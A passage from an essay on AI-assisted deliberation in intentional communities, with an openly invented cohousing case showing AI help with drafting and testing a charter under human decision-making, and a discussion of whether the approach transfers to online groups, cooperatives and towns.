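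Agreement can also rise because a summary leaves out the disagreement. Weinberg gives the example of 10,000 comments on a transit plan, 200 of which raise a concern about one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary that looks accurate might fold them into a category called "community impact". Weinberg would bar any tool from public use if independent tests show that it loses dissenting views more often than human summarisers do. Adjusting the weight given to a minority can't settle the matter, because people may disagree about what that weight should be. The Habermas Machine's revised statements gave minorities more than their share of weight. Tessler and colleagues consider this over-weighting, but a group that worries about being unfair to its minorities might want it.

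Satisfaction is no better as a single target because, as Enríquez and colleagues observe, people may prefer validation to challenge. Pournaras and colleagues argue more broadly that there is no established science of what a social system should maximise, and that things people care about, such as friendship and solidarity, tend to be left out because they are hard to measure.

Measuring may still be useful despite the critics' objections. Once or twice a year, a community could review several measures together, such as whether people kept their promises, whether the same members keep losing, and who has stopped coming to meetings. It could also ask members who left recently why they did. People should then decide what the results mean, and the AI shouldn't adjust its behaviour to improve them.

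### An invented case: Alder Court writes a charter

Alder Court is an invented cohousing group, used here as an illustration, not as evidence. It has 60 residents, 44 of them adults, in 24 households. They want a charter, and most are willing to use an AI. The six who are not write their points on cards, and a volunteer brings these to the meetings without entering them into the system.

| Stage | What the AI does | What members do | What the group records |
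|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting views | Sorts them by topic and shows each writer where it put theirs | Write or dictate their views, then correct the sorting | Views that people agree to share |
| Drafting | Writes three drafts and lists the conflicts each leaves open | Criticise the drafts in small groups, with cards read aloud | Drafts, criticisms and minority versions |
| Testing | Applies each clause to 20 imaginary situations | Decide what to do about clauses that give unclear results | Unclear clauses, and who will settle them |
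| Adopting | Nothing | Vote in person and sign up for the work | The result, objections, jobs and a review date |

The idea of letting people correct the sorting comes from Weinberg. The testing stage adapts a method from *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which deals with rules that sound clear until someone has to apply them. The paper lists pairs of contradictory proposals from the public in the Collective Constitutional AI project. For example, one person wanted AI to "always be intensely honest", and another wanted it always to take people's feelings into account. Many people would agree to both. The paper also uses five open models to evaluate rules in 1,000 scenarios and ranks the rules by entropy, a measure of how much the results vary.

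For a yes-or-no question, if a share *p* of the models answer yes, the entropy is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A community can look for unclear clauses in its draft rules by asking five AI models to apply them to imaginary situations and measuring the entropy of their yes-or-no answers. The entropy is 0 bits when all five agree, 0.72 when they divide four to one, and 0.97 when they divide three to two. Alder Court's draft contains the clauses "Animals are welcome in our common life" and "Every resident can use every shared room". In one imaginary situation, a dog is at dinner in the common house when a resident has asthma. Three models would admit the dog and two wouldn't, so the clauses need attention. This test can miss problems, because five models with similar training may agree on a reading that the residents would reject.

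The residents don't yet have a dog, so they mark that point "underdetermined", a label they borrow from Beltoft and colleagues, and ask a pets circle of six to settle it if it comes up. They adopt the charter by consensus on their second attempt. If that had failed, they would have voted, as Shannon Farm's rules allow.

Eight months later, a couple start bringing their two dogs to common dinners, and a neighbour with asthma stops coming. She asks the AI what the charter says. It quotes both clauses, tells her the group has left the question open, and asks what she thinks the couple would say. It doesn't tell her she is right. She speaks to the couple, who offer to sit at the far end of the room, but her breathing doesn't improve. A trained neighbour then mediates, without AI because the couple don't want it there. She and the couple agree about what happened but not about what the rule should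 be, so they take the question to the pets circle.

The circle first asks a person with legal knowledge whether disability law limits what it can decide, because a group can't vote away a legal duty and an AI may get the law wrong. The AI collects the relevant decisions and drafts two possible rules, with the reasons residents have given for each. After hearing from everyone who wants to speak, the circle decides to keep dogs out of the dining room on the four days a week with common meals. Dogs may come in on the other three days, and the owners agree to clean the room afterwards. Any resident has a week to call for a full meeting, but nobody does.

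The record contains the rule, the reasons for it, one circle member's objection and the owners' promise to clean. It leaves out what the neighbour told the AI and what anyone said in mediation. The rule expires after a year unless the circle renews it. There is a precedent for a fixed review in Paris. Claudia Chwalisz writes in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's essays that members of a permanent citizens' assembly worked with politicians and officials to turn 43 ideas on homelessness into 20 measures. The city council adopted these in July 2024 and committed to reviewing progress after one year.

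At Alder Court's review, nobody has complained, and the neighbour eats in the common house again. But the meal sign-up sheets show that the couple with the dogs haven't come to dinner since the spring. A system that counted only complaints would report a complete success. Someone needs to visit the couple and ask why they stopped coming.

### Does any of this apply outside communes?

Most of the people in this research chose to join their community, and they meet its other members every day. Both facts matter a lot at Alder Court. The neighbour knows where the couple live, and all three expect to stay.

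Joining an online group may take a minute and leaving even less, so lock-in is a minor concern. Knowing who is a member is a bigger one, because one person can open ten accounts or run ten agents. Requiring some money or effort to join could be more useful online than in a commune, provided it screens out fake accounts without excluding poor people. An online group can't rely on quiet pressure at dinner, but the proposals on prompts and appeals transfer well, since Neumann and colleagues wrote theirs for online communities with volunteer moderators.

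Members of a workers' or housing cooperative share property and can free-ride, so the findings on ownership, monitoring and proportionate benefits probably apply to them. But many join for a wage or a cheaper flat and don't want to settle their values together. A short set of working rules may serve them better than a charter about the purpose of life.

Towns differ most. Many residents were born there or moved for a job, and leaving can mean selling a house and changing schools, so their staying doesn't show consent. A town also can't screen out uncommitted people by asking for sacrifices, or expel people who break its rules. And it has far more people to hear from. Weinberg reports that Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse over 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land, more than a meeting could have handled. At that scale, residents can't check an AI summary against what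 they know of their neighbours, so the town needs staff who can audit it. Weinberg finds that most public bodies don't have such staff.
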